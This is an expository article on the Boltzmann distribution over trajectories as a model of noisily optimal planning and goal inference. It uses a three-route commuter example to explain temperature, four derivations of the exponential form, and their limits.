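# Boltzmann-distributed trajectories as a model of noisily optimal planning

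## The model, its terms and a three-route example

A Boltzmann distribution over trajectories is a probability model of an agent that plans well but not perfectly. It assigns every path the agent could take from a start to a goal a probability that falls exponentially as the path's cost rises. Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the form in 1868, in work on gases, to relate the probability of a state to its energy and to the temperature. In planning, cost replaces energy, and "temperature" is a parameter that sets how far the agent's choices stray from the lowest-cost path. Cognitive scientists use the model to explain how people infer each other's goals, and roboticists use it to predict where someone is walking or driving. Economists use the same formula to model choices among a list of options, and call it the multinomial logit model.

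### The trouble with assuming perfect planning

Suppose an observer sees part of an agent's behaviour and wants to infer its goal. A natural first assumption is that the agent always takes an optimal path. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) builds a method on this assumption. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions, and keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains those actions in that order. In the paper's first example, an agent leaves room A of a building for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and, some time later, from F to G. At least one optimal route to I and at least one to K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

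This deduction is sound only if the agent never wastes a step. A single needless step can rule out the agent's true goal, and later evidence cannot restore it. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observations under that goal, and once that second number is zero, the product stays at zero. The tests in the 2009 paper could not expose this problem because the observed actions in all of its more than 2,400 test problems came from optimal plans.

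In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner called the assumption of "perfectly rational" agents an important limitation of their 2009 method, and opened with a case where it fails. An agent starts at the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six possible goals. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The agent reaches goal E by a path somewhat longer than the shortest. Because that path fits no lowest-cost plan for any of the six goals, the 2009 method rules out all of them, including E.

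The 2009 paper noted that its method filters goals without weighting them, and suggested giving each goal a weight equal to the extra cost that the observed actions would force on an agent pursuing it. A goal is less probable when this extra cost is greater. The suggestion did not include a rule for turning extra cost into probability, but the Boltzmann distribution provides one.

### Terms and formula

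A trajectory, or path, is a sequence of states and actions from a start to an end. A state is the part of the situation that affects what can happen next, such as the agent's position on the grid. The cost of a path is a number, the total of what the planner wants to avoid along the way.

The components of the cost depend on the problem. Ramírez and Geffner add up a fixed cost for each action. Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains*, model movement through open space with obstacles, using a cost with one term for smoothness and another for obstacle avoidance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work mostly with reward, which is cost with the sign reversed, and treat a driver's cost as a trade-off among time, safety, stress, fuel and other things. A path's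 excess cost is its cost minus that of the lowest-cost path for the same task. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

For a noisily optimal planner, meaning one that usually takes low-cost paths but not always the cheapest, the model is

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)/T) / Z

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The top of the fraction is a weight, which is always positive and shrinks to about 37% of its value each time the cost goes up by T. Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of these weights over all allowed paths (an integral if the paths form a continuum). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one.

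T is the temperature. It has the same units as cost, because an exponent has to be a pure number. If cost is in minutes, a temperature of 1 minute is the same as one of 60 seconds. Many authors write β for 1/T and call it the inverse temperature or the rationality parameter, with higher values meaning choices closer to optimal. The name "rationality parameter" can mislead, because how rational an agent is also depends on the scale of the cost function that β multiplies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, set their version of β to 20, but we can't tell from that number how rational their simulated agents are without knowing the scale of the costs.

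### Three routes to work

A commuter who cares only about time has three routes to the office, which take 10, 11 and 13 minutes. At a temperature of 1 minute, the weights are exp(−10), exp(−11) and exp(−13), or about 0.0000454, 0.0000167 and 0.0000023. They sum to Z = 0.0000644. Dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (the total is slightly over one because of rounding). The same calculation at a lower and a higher temperature gives the other columns.

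| Route | Excess cost | T = 0.2 min | T = 1 min | T = 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0.993 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 11 minutes | 1 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 13 minutes | 3 | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

At T = 0.2 the commuter is close to a perfect planner. The zero in that column is rounded from a probability of about three in ten million. At T = 5 the quickest route is still the most probable of the three, but the commuter takes one of the slower two more often than not. The statement "the cheapest path is the most probable path" only compares single paths with each other, so it can be true of an agent that is suboptimal most of the time.

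The probabilities depend only on the differences between the routes' costs. If every trip began with a five-minute walk to the car, the routes would take 15, 16 and 18 minutes. Each weight and their sum Z would shrink by the same factor, exp(−5/T), which cancels. We can therefore use the excess costs 0, 1 and 3, whose weights at T = 1 are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, call this property translation invariance and prove it for a family of models in which people choose the option with the highest payoff after a random disturbance. The property also implies that, with T fixed, a one-minute saving affects people's choices as much on a ten-hour trip as on a ten-minute one, which is not obviously true.

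By contrast, doubling every route's travel time while keeping T fixed has the same effect as halving T, so the commuter looks more careful.

### What "approximately rational" commits one to

The formula is more precise than the phrase "approximately rational". At any positive temperature, a lower-cost path is more probable than a higher-cost one. Paths of equal cost have equal probability, a property that Ziebart and colleagues state in terms of reward. The model therefore does not fit a commuter who has two 10-minute routes and takes the same one every morning out of habit, unless the modeller includes the habit in the cost.

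The formula also gives every allowed path a nonzero probability, so the observer avoids the zeros of the 2009 method. Choice theorists have disputed this assumption most directly. In the theory of random choice, the corresponding assumption is called positivity, and it means that each option in any pair has some chance of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, consider positivity unduly restrictive because it can permit the choice of options that are plainly worse than others. They prove that dropping it leaves a two-stage rule, in which the agent first keeps only the options that are best by some fixed preference and then chooses among them with exponential weights. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, drop positivity for a more practical reason,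 which is that some alternatives may never appear in the data.

The objection is weaker for path models than it might seem. At T = 1 minute, a route one hour longer than the best gets a weight of exp(−60), below 10⁻²⁶. This is effectively zero for prediction, but it can still matter for inference, because the observer compares goals, and a path that is wildly improbable under every goal may still be far less improbable under one of them. The modeller can always rule out some paths, such as driving the wrong way up a one-way street, but if somebody then takes one, it has zero probability under every goal and the observer cannot use it to compare them.

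### Errors that ignore what they cost

A planner can make mistakes without following the exponential form. A simpler planner takes the best option most of the time and errs at a fixed rate, no matter how much worse the result is. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, describe a rule of this sort for learning agents, called ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise picks the one that looks best. They object that the rule treats all actions other than the best alike, whether they look promising or hopeless. Goeree and colleagues make the same distinction in economics, between "trembles" that are unrelated to payoffs and errors that become rarer as the loss in payoff grows.

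The three routes show how the fixed-rate and Boltzmann models differ. Suppose the fixed-rate commuter has the same 0.71 chance of taking the quickest route, with the remainder split evenly, about 0.145 each, between the 11-minute and 13-minute routes. If roadworks lengthen the slowest route from 13 minutes to an hour, the fixed-rate commuter still takes it about one morning in seven, but under the Boltzmann model at T = 1 its probability falls below one in a billion billion. If instead the slowest route stays at 13 minutes and the middle one shortens to 10 minutes and 1 second, the Boltzmann probabilities become 0.49, 0.48 and 0.02, so the commuter is nearly indifferent between the two quickest routes. The fixed-rate commuter is still almost five times as likely to take the quickest route as the middle one, although it saves only a second.

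Experiments on perception favour the cost-sensitive pattern. People seldom make mistakes about which of two lights is brighter, or which of two sounds is louder, when the difference is large. Goeree and colleagues describe how the chance of a right answer falls towards one half as the difference goes to zero. A fixed error rate may still suit slips unrelated to the stakes, such as pressing the wrong button, and unlike strict optimality it gives suboptimal choices a nonzero probability. But when it applies to whole paths, an observer using it can't distinguish a small detour from an absurd one, and the size of a detour is often the best evidence about where somebody is going.

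### Description or mechanism

On the "as if" reading, the distribution describes how often each path occurs without explaining why, so the model doesn't assume that the commuter deliberately randomizes. Goeree and colleagues mention two different possible sources of the randomness in such models. One is errors of perception, which lead the same person facing the same options to decide differently on another day. The other is differences between people that the modeller has not measured. The column for T = 1 could describe one commuter who misjudges the traffic afresh each morning, or a large group of commuters who each take the same route every day.

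The two explanations lead to different predictions when the observer sees the same person twice. Suppose someone takes the 13-minute route on Monday. The probability that they take it again on Tuesday is 0.04 if each morning's route is an independent draw, but close to 1 if the spread comes from fixed differences between people.

On the literal reading, the agent samples its path from the distribution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume something near this. Their agents draw motion plans from a Monte Carlo approximation of the Boltzmann distribution, using an algorithm that proposes random paths and adjusts them towards the target probabilities. The reasons are largely computational, since Z can't be calculated exactly in continuous space and the algorithm also produces an unbiased estimate of it. The researchers tested the method on 45 trajectories that they had generated themselves, across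 five two-dimensional scenes. This is a fair test of whether the inference works, but it gives no evidence that people plan by sampling.

### From single choices to whole paths

The exponential rule entered the study of behaviour through mathematical psychology. In 1959 Duncan Luce showed that if choice probabilities are positive and satisfy a consistency condition he called the choice axiom, they must equal exponential weights divided by their sum. Luce later called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", a phrase that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use as their title. His theory deals with choices between single items on a list and does not cover planning.

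In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe applied the rule to agents that plan. They were responding to the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who proposed that infants deduce an agent's goal by assuming that it acts efficiently. Baker and colleagues thought pure deduction too brittle because observed behaviour leaves too much uncertain, and Ramírez and Geffner later had much the same concern. They proposed a "soft" principle of rationality instead, in which the probability of an action in a given state is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the expected value of the state the action leads to, minus the cost of the action. This allows for imperfect planning and for unexplained deviations from the direct path.

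That rule acts on one step at a time. Three years later, in a study of taxi drivers' routes, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to entire paths. They derived it from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds no preferences beyond those the data require. Ramírez and Geffner also derive their 2010 method from whole plans, assuming that a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−β·cost) and approximating by counting only the cheapest plans. The stepwise and whole-path versions give the same probabilities when the commuter's only decision is which of three roads to take at the first junction. With more junctions, they can assign different probabilities to the same path, even when the costs and the temperature are identical.

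## Why the probabilities are exponential in cost

Many formulas give lower-cost paths a higher probability. For example, if each path's weight were one divided by its cost, the commuter's 10-, 11- and 13-minute routes would have probabilities of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The case for the exponential rests on four derivations. The first treats it as the most cautious guess of an observer who knows only the average cost, and the second as the only rule that meets certain consistency conditions. The third assumes an agent that picks the option that looks best but misjudges costs in a particular way, and the fourth assumes an agent that balances the quality of its choice against the effort of deliberating.

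### An observer who knows only the average cost

Suppose an observer knows how long each of the three routes takes and that the commuter's trips average 10.36 minutes, but doesn't know which route the commuter took each day. Many distributions over the routes fit that average. For example, the commuter might take the quickest route on 64% of days and the 11-minute route on the rest, or the quickest on 88% and the 13-minute route on the rest.

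In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy for choosing among such distributions. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally probable. The principle is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would assume information that the observer doesn't have.

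To find it, we maximise the entropy under two constraints: the probabilities must add to one, and the average cost must match the known figure. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches an unknown number to each constraint, here α and β, and sets the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero:

−ln p − 1 − α − β·cost = 0

This gives p = exp(−1 − α) · exp(−β·cost). The first factor is the same for every path, so it must be 1/Z, and β is whatever value gives the required average cost. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one solution. For an average of 10.36 minutes, β is 1 per minute and the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, as before. Their entropy is 0.71, compared with 0.66 and 0.37 for the two alternatives above.

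Ziebart and colleagues did not know their taxi drivers' cost function, so they constrained several averages, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. Each average has its own multiplier, and these multipliers are the model's weights on miles and turns.

This derivation describes the observer's uncertainty and assumes nothing about the agent's mind, not even that the agent wants to save time. If the trips averaged 11.33 minutes, the plain average of the three routes, β would be zero, and a higher average would make β negative and the slowest route the most probable. The preference for faster routes therefore comes entirely from the data. If the observer also knew how much the travel times varied, the same steps would add a cost-squared term to the exponent. So the derivation supports the basic model only where average cost is the one relevant fact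 about behaviour.

### Odds that depend only on cost differences

Luce's choice axiom amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. Luce derived exponential weights from it, but the exponents need not depend on cost, because we can write any positive weight as an exponential. Weights equal to one over cost also satisfy IIA.

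The connection between cost and probability comes from a second premise, that the odds between two paths depend only on the difference in their costs. Weighting each path by one over its cost violates this premise. The odds of the 10-minute route over the 11-minute route are then 1.10 to 1, but adding a five-minute walk to both lowers them to 1.07 to 1, even though the difference is still one minute.

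Let ψ(d) be the odds of a path over another that costs d more. Take three paths A, B and C, where B costs d₁ more than A and C costs d₂ more than B. The odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂)

This is one of Cauchy's functional equations. It implies that the odds for a two-minute advantage are the square of the odds for one minute, and the odds for half a minute are the square root. The same reasoning determines ψ at every rational number of minutes. If lower-cost paths are always more probable, ψ is increasing, which also determines its values at irrational numbers of minutes. The only solution is then ψ(d) = exp(βd), with β positive. With β = 1 per minute, a one-minute advantage gives odds of 2.72 to 1 and a two-minute advantage gives 7.39 to 1.

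IIA ensures that one function ψ applies to every set of paths. No such function exists for the fixed-rate commuter, who errs on 29% of mornings whatever the cost. When only the 11- and 13-minute routes are open, the odds of this commuter taking the shorter one are about 2.4 to 1. Once the 10-minute route opens, both of the others count as errors and the odds between them become even. At T = 1, a Boltzmann commuter's odds are 7.4 to 1 in both situations. If there are only two options, IIA imposes no constraint because there is no third option to add or remove, and many other increasing functions of the cost difference would work as well as the exponential.

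Each premise has a weak point: cost differences may matter less on long trips, and IIA has difficulty with paths that overlap.

### The value of having a choice

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) extends this argument from the probabilities of options to the value of having them. Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. If we value a noisy chooser in the same way, an extra option can make it worse off. For example, a commuter with only the 10-minute route averages 10 minutes, but at T = 1, opening the 11-minute route raises the average to 10.27. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers often add a bonus proportional to the entropy of the agent's choices, which removes this effect but violates Independence. This conflict motivates the paper.

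Pitis separates chance, the randomness that the world imposes (such as a bridge closure), from choice, the agent's own selection among actions. Independence applies only to chance. An agent that still has a choice can adapt to what it learns, so its position may be worth more than a fixed lottery with the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes two kinds of IIA. Policy IIA is the premise of the previous derivation, that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and it gives the exponential form through Cauchy's equation. The new assumption, value IIA, requires an action's probability to depend only on how much the agent would lose if that action were removed, with the same function relating the two for every set of actions. Pitis also assumes that better actions are more probable and that improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

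In terms of cost, let f(p) be the loss from removing an option of probability p. With two options, removing either one leaves the cost of the other, so f(p₁) − f(p₂) must equal the cost of option 2 minus the cost of option 1. By the exponential rule, that difference is T ln(p₁/p₂). With three options, a second equation comes from building up the set in two different orders, which must give the same total. Pitis proves that only f(p) = −T ln(1 − p) satisfies both equations. Adding up these terms gives the cost of facing the whole set:

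average cost − T · entropy = −T ln Z

This quantity is called the soft minimum cost. For the three routes at T = 1, it is 10.36 − 0.71 = 9.65 minutes. Closing the 11-minute route, which has a probability of 0.26, raises the soft minimum cost by −ln(0.74), or 0.30 minutes, to 9.95 minutes. Opening a new route always lowers it, though a very slow route lowers it by almost nothing.

The plain average cannot satisfy Value IIA. If two routes are equally quick, each has probability 1/2, and if three are equally quick, each has probability 1/3. Removing a route leaves the average unchanged in both cases, so a loss of zero would have to correspond to two different probabilities.

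Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption" that the argument relies heavily on, and shows that, given the other premises, it is equivalent to a simpler condition. This condition is that a small improvement in one option must benefit the agent in proportion to how often the agent takes that option. It sounds more natural than Value IIA, but once the probabilities are exponential, integrating it once gives the entropy bonus, so someone who doubts the bonus has little reason to accept the condition.

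The theorem gives limited support to a model of human paths, for two reasons. First, Pitis offers the axioms as norms for designed agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people choose. Second, the theorem covers the choice among actions in each state, and Pitis leaves open whether IIA at every step implies IIA between whole trajectories.

### Choosing the best option under noise

An agent may also try to take the lowest-cost path but misjudge the costs. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare stimuli through noisy internal impressions and pick the stimulus that makes the strongest impression. A commuter who chooses this way estimates each route's travel time with a random error and takes the route that seems quickest.

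The choice probabilities depend on the shape of the errors. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution. The exponential rule follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or extreme value distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on one side. Suppose the perceived cost of each path is its true cost minus T·G, where the values of G are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that this leads to Luce's rule. It uses the fact that G has the same distribution as −ln Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of one. If w is the path's Boltzmann weight, exp(−cost/T), then

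perceived cost = cost + T ln Y = T ln(Y/w)

The path that seems to have the lowest cost is therefore the one with the smallest Y/w. This ratio is the waiting time for a random event whose rate is the path's weight w, so the chosen path is the one whose event happens first. The probability that a given path's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann probability.

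Here temperature measures the size of the errors. A Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28T, so at a temperature of 1 minute the commuter typically misjudges each route by a little over a minute.

Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise is sufficient to produce Luce's axiom. Yellott asked whether it is also necessary. It isn't necessary for choices between two options, since other distributions give the same probabilities. But if an experiment covers three options and every pair among them, only Gumbel noise reproduces the axiom. This result requires that the errors add to each option's value, are independent, and share one distribution, and that every choice probability lies strictly between zero and one. If the errors may be correlated, we cannot infer their distribution from choices.

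Yellott also derives Gumbel noise from a weaker condition than IIA. If someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent errors, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for any number of copies. They do so because the best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw, shifted by a constant that is the same for all three drinks. The argument assumes, rather oddly, that the person makes a separate error about each of ten indistinguishable cups.

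Apart from such arguments, there is little reason to prefer Gumbel errors to normal ones. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification. Pitis sketches a possible one for planners. Under suitable conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards a Gumbel distribution, so a planner that repeatedly takes the best of many noisy estimates might end up with roughly Gumbel errors. Nobody has yet made this argument exact for sequential decisions. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for paths, because a commuter who misjudges one road misjudges every route that uses it.

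The shape of the error distribution hardly matters for small detours. If one route is a minute slower than another, Gumbel errors at T = 1 give the slower route a probability of 27%, and normal errors with the same standard deviation give it 29%. If it is ten minutes slower, the probability is about one in 22,000 with Gumbel errors and one in 57 million with normal errors. Both are negligible for predicting the commuter's route, but an observer who sees somebody take the long detour would draw very different conclusions from the two models.

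### Deliberation that has a price

In the fourth derivation the agent starts with a default distribution over paths, which describes what it would do without thinking, and pays for every departure from it. A standard measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/p₀), where p₀ is the default. It is zero when p equals p₀ and positive otherwise. The agent chooses p to minimise

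average cost + T · Σ p ln(p/p₀)

The distribution that minimizes the expression above is p* = p₀ · exp(−cost/T) / Z, which is the default multiplied by the Boltzmann weight and rescaled. Z is now the sum of p₀ · exp(−cost/T) over all paths. The expression equals T times the divergence of p from p*, minus T ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, the minimum is at p*.

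Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue for this measure of effort from three axioms about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability p of the smaller set given the larger one, it increases as p decreases, and narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing at once. These axioms force the cost to be −T ln p, by essentially the same functional equation as before, in logarithmic form. Ortega and Braun's physical model is a gas molecule in a box, where a piston must do work proportional to −ln p to confine the molecule to a fraction p of the volume.

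With a uniform default, p₀ is the same for every path and cancels, which leaves the basic model. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) makes the same point about the ordinary logit formula. With any other default, the probabilities can be quite different, for example if the commuter has a habit of taking the 13-minute route.

| Route | Default | T = 0.2 min | T = 1 min | T = 5 min |
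|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.993 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 11 minutes | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 13 minutes | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

At T = 1 the slowest route has a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.04 under a uniform default. As T rises, the choice probabilities approach the habitual default rather than a uniform distribution. The default can therefore represent a commuter who takes the same one of two equally quick roads every morning, without changing the travel times.

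Multiplying a path's weight by its default probability p₀ has the same effect as subtracting T ln p₀ from its cost, so observed choices alone cannot separate a habit from a preference. A modeller who is free to pick any default can reproduce any distribution that gives every path a positive probability. A uniform default is not always neutral either, because when paths form a continuum, a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another.

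The derivation applies directly to whole paths. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, uses it for complete sequences of control inputs to a robot or vehicle, where the default is the controller's ordinary behaviour. However, Honda introduces the exponential as an assumption about how likely a path of a given cost is to count as optimal. Honda calls it a convenient choice and mentions a method that uses a cost threshold instead.

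### Where the default and the effort come from

Solving this minimisation problem explicitly would be harder for an agent than looking for the lowest-cost path. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent samples options at random, keeps the best one so far and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An observer can describe the outcome with exponential weights. Ortega and Braun prove that the distribution of the best of n samples approaches a Boltzmann distribution with inverse temperature n as n grows.

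That support is weaker than it appears. When n is large, both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option, so they would agree almost regardless of their details. With few samples they can differ a lot. A commuter who thinks of a route at random twice and takes the quicker of the two has probabilities of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 for the three routes, from quickest to slowest. These depend only on the order of the routes, so, as with the fixed-rate commuter, lengthening the slowest one to an hour would not change them.

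Matějka and McKay give a fuller account of both the effort and the default. Their agent doesn't know each option's payoff, but can gather any information it likes before choosing. The cost of that information is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the agent needs to ask. The agent's best strategy gives choice probabilities of the default-times-exponential form, with payoff in place of negative cost and T as the cost per unit of information. The default is the agent's average frequency of choosing each option across the situations it expects to meet, so prior beliefs and the unit cost of information determine it, and the modeller is not free to set it.

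The plain exponential rule follows when the options are interchangeable in the agent's prior beliefs, as they are for a newcomer who can't tell the three roads apart before checking the traffic. A commuter who has driven the roads for years expects them to differ, and should favour the one that is usually quickest even on days when it is slow. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the entropy-based cost. With that cost, an agent may also decide in advance that some option is never worth considering, and so choose it with a probability of exactly zero.

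### How much the agreement proves

Pitis presents six derivations of the Boltzmann form as independent and regards their convergence as evidence of its "structural importance". But the derivations overlap, as Pitis partly recognises in calling IIA the common thread among several of them. Given independent errors and at least three options, Gumbel noise and IIA imply each other, so the noise derivation adds support only to the extent that there are reasons other than IIA to assume Gumbel noise. The maximum-entropy observer and the deliberating agent with a uniform default also solve the same mathematical problem. Ortega and Braun point out that the observer maximises entropy at a fixed average cost, a principle of estimation, while the agent minimises average cost at a fixed entropy, a principle of decision. The six derivations are therefore closer to two arguments, one from IIA and one from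 entropy.

These arguments also lead to different predictions outside the simplest case. When errors are independent of the set of options, as in the noise model, adding an option can never make an existing one more probable. Matějka and McKay construct a case where it does. An agent can take a safe option with a reward of one half, or a risky one with a reward of 1 in an unlikely state and nothing otherwise. Finding out the state isn't worth the effort, so the agent always takes the safe option. Adding a third option, with a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other, makes it worthwhile to find out. An agent that learns that the unlikely state has occurred will then sometimes take the risky option.

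None of the derivations shows that people choose in this way. Yellott reports that in experiments with pairs of options, Luce's rule and Thurstone's normal model make almost identical predictions and both fit well, so researchers could not use most of the early data to choose between them. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) describes an experiment in which people sorted sounds into eight categories of loudness. The results departed substantially from Luce's model, especially when payoffs favoured some answers, but not significantly from the Thurstone model. However, the experiment had only two subjects, and sorting sounds is very different from planning a route. According to *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory*, researchers seem to choose between the two families of models more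 from tradition than for theoretical or empirical reasons.

A more basic objection is that human errors may not be noise around the optimum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual justifications from Luce's axiom, maximum entropy and the cost of deliberation, and argues that people deviate from the optimum systematically, citing framing effects, anchoring and the misjudgement of small probabilities. If a commuter overestimates the time on one road every day, no temperature applied to the true travel times will describe the result well. A modeller could use the commuter's mistaken estimates as the costs, but would need some way to learn them.

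Pitis suggests testing IIA directly by checking whether the odds between two options change when others are added or removed. Even where behaviour passes this test, the value of the temperature T remains open. The axioms leave it as a free constant, and the other derivations tie it to an average cost, an error size or a price of information that still has to be measured. Choices alone determine only the ratio of cost to T.

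## How temperature sets the spread of paths

A path with excess cost d is exp(−d/T) times as probable as the optimal path, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. It is half as probable when d = 0.69T and a tenth as probable when d = 2.3T. At T = 1 minute, the commuter takes the quickest route ten times as often as one that is 2.3 minutes longer. The time lost on an average morning also depends on how many other routes there are and how long they take.

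### Very low and very high temperatures

As T approaches zero, exp(−d/T) goes to zero for every path that isn't optimal, so all the probability goes to the optimal path, or is split equally if several tie. As T grows, exp(−d/T) approaches one for every path and the distribution becomes uniform. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the model for what a person expects of a robot that has to visit several targets. The person expects the shortest tour in the low-temperature limit and considers every order of targets equally likely in the high-temperature limit.

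Even at infinite temperature, the agent reaches the goal, because every allowed path ends there. The commuter still gets to the office, but by a route chosen without regard to time.

As T rises, the commuter with a habit approaches that habit rather than a uniform distribution over routes. Kivimäki, Shimbo and Saerens (2012), in *Developments in the theory of randomized shortest paths*, study a walker in a network who by default picks each next link at random until reaching the destination. Raising T gradually shifts the walker from the shortest path to this random walk, which can be extremely long in a large network.

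### Why a higher temperature never lowers the average cost

The proof is easiest in terms of β = 1/T. Differentiating ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−β·cost), gives

d(ln Z)/dβ = −(average cost)

Differentiating again gives

d(average cost)/dβ = −(variance of cost)

The second equation holds because raising β lowers the probability of each path with above-average cost and raises the probability of each path with below-average cost, in proportion to the difference from the average. Variance can't be negative, so the average cost never rises with β and never falls with T. Its slope in T is the variance divided by T². *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves the same result for expected utility and shows that the change is strict unless all options are equally good. Entropy also rises with temperature. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) derives this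 from the same two derivatives, finding that the slope of entropy in β is −β times the variance.

For the three routes, the mean excess is 0.007 minutes at T = 0.2, 0.36 minutes at T = 1 and 1.04 minutes at T = 5. As T grows further, it approaches 1.33 minutes, the plain average of 0, 1 and 3. At T = 1 the variance is 0.44, so a small rise in temperature should increase the mean excess by 0.44 minutes per minute of temperature. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 increases it by 0.043 minutes, close to the predicted 0.044.

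As the temperature rises, the 11-minute route becomes more probable only while it is slower than the average trip. Its probability peaks at about 35% near T = 4.3, where the average trip takes 11 minutes, and then falls towards one-third.

### A limit on the average loss

The model also limits how much an agent can lose on average. The soft minimum cost, −T ln Z, is never above the lowest cost, because Z includes the cheapest path's weight plus other positive terms. It also equals the average cost minus T times the entropy. Combining these two facts, and using the fact that the entropy of N options is at most ln N, we get

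mean excess cost ≤ T · entropy ≤ T ln N

For three routes, ln N is 1.10, so the limit is 1.10 minutes at T = 1 and 5.5 minutes at T = 5. The actual losses are well below these limits, at 0.36 and 1.04 minutes. The limit is loose when there are few routes. With three routes at T = 1, no combination of travel times produces a mean loss above 0.46 minutes.

The limit holds however bad the other paths are, because a path's probability falls faster than its excess cost grows. The fixed-rate commuter's average loss has no such limit, and it exceeds seven minutes a morning when the slowest route takes an hour.

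The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of paths. Going from three paths to a million raises it from 1.1T to 13.8T. This growth hardly matters for a list of routes drawn up by hand, but the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with their length, and then ln N grows in proportion to length.

### Many mediocre paths against one good one

Suppose there is one path of cost 10 and 1,000 paths of cost 15. At T = 0.5, each of the other paths has a weight of exp(−10), or 0.000045, relative to the best. Together they have a weight of 0.045, so the best path has a probability of 1/1.045, or 96%. At T = 1, each has a relative weight of 0.0067 and their combined weight is 6.7, which reduces the best path's probability to 13%. The best path is still 148 times as probable as any other single path.

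The 1,000 costlier paths are together as likely as the best path when 1,000 · exp(−5/T) = 1, which gives T = 5/ln 1000, or about 0.72. Above that temperature, they are more likely. In general, N equally costly paths are together as likely as the best path when T equals their excess cost divided by ln N.

The soft minimum cost combines the number of paths in a group and their costs into a single cost. For the group of 1,000 paths, it is 15 − T ln 1000. The Boltzmann formula gives the same odds between the group and the best path, which costs 10, as it would if the group were a single path with this soft minimum cost.

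| T | Soft minimum cost of the 1,000 paths | Probability of the best path | Mean excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 0.72 | 10.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 13% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1% | 4.9 |

The soft minimum cost measures how attractive a set of paths is to a noisy chooser, not what any one trip costs. No trip costs 8.1 or 1.2, and above T = 2.2 the group's soft minimum cost is negative. Each extra path makes the set more attractive, and the formula treats distinct alternatives and near-copies alike. Whether an extra path should make the set more attractive to a real commuter depends on which of the two it is.

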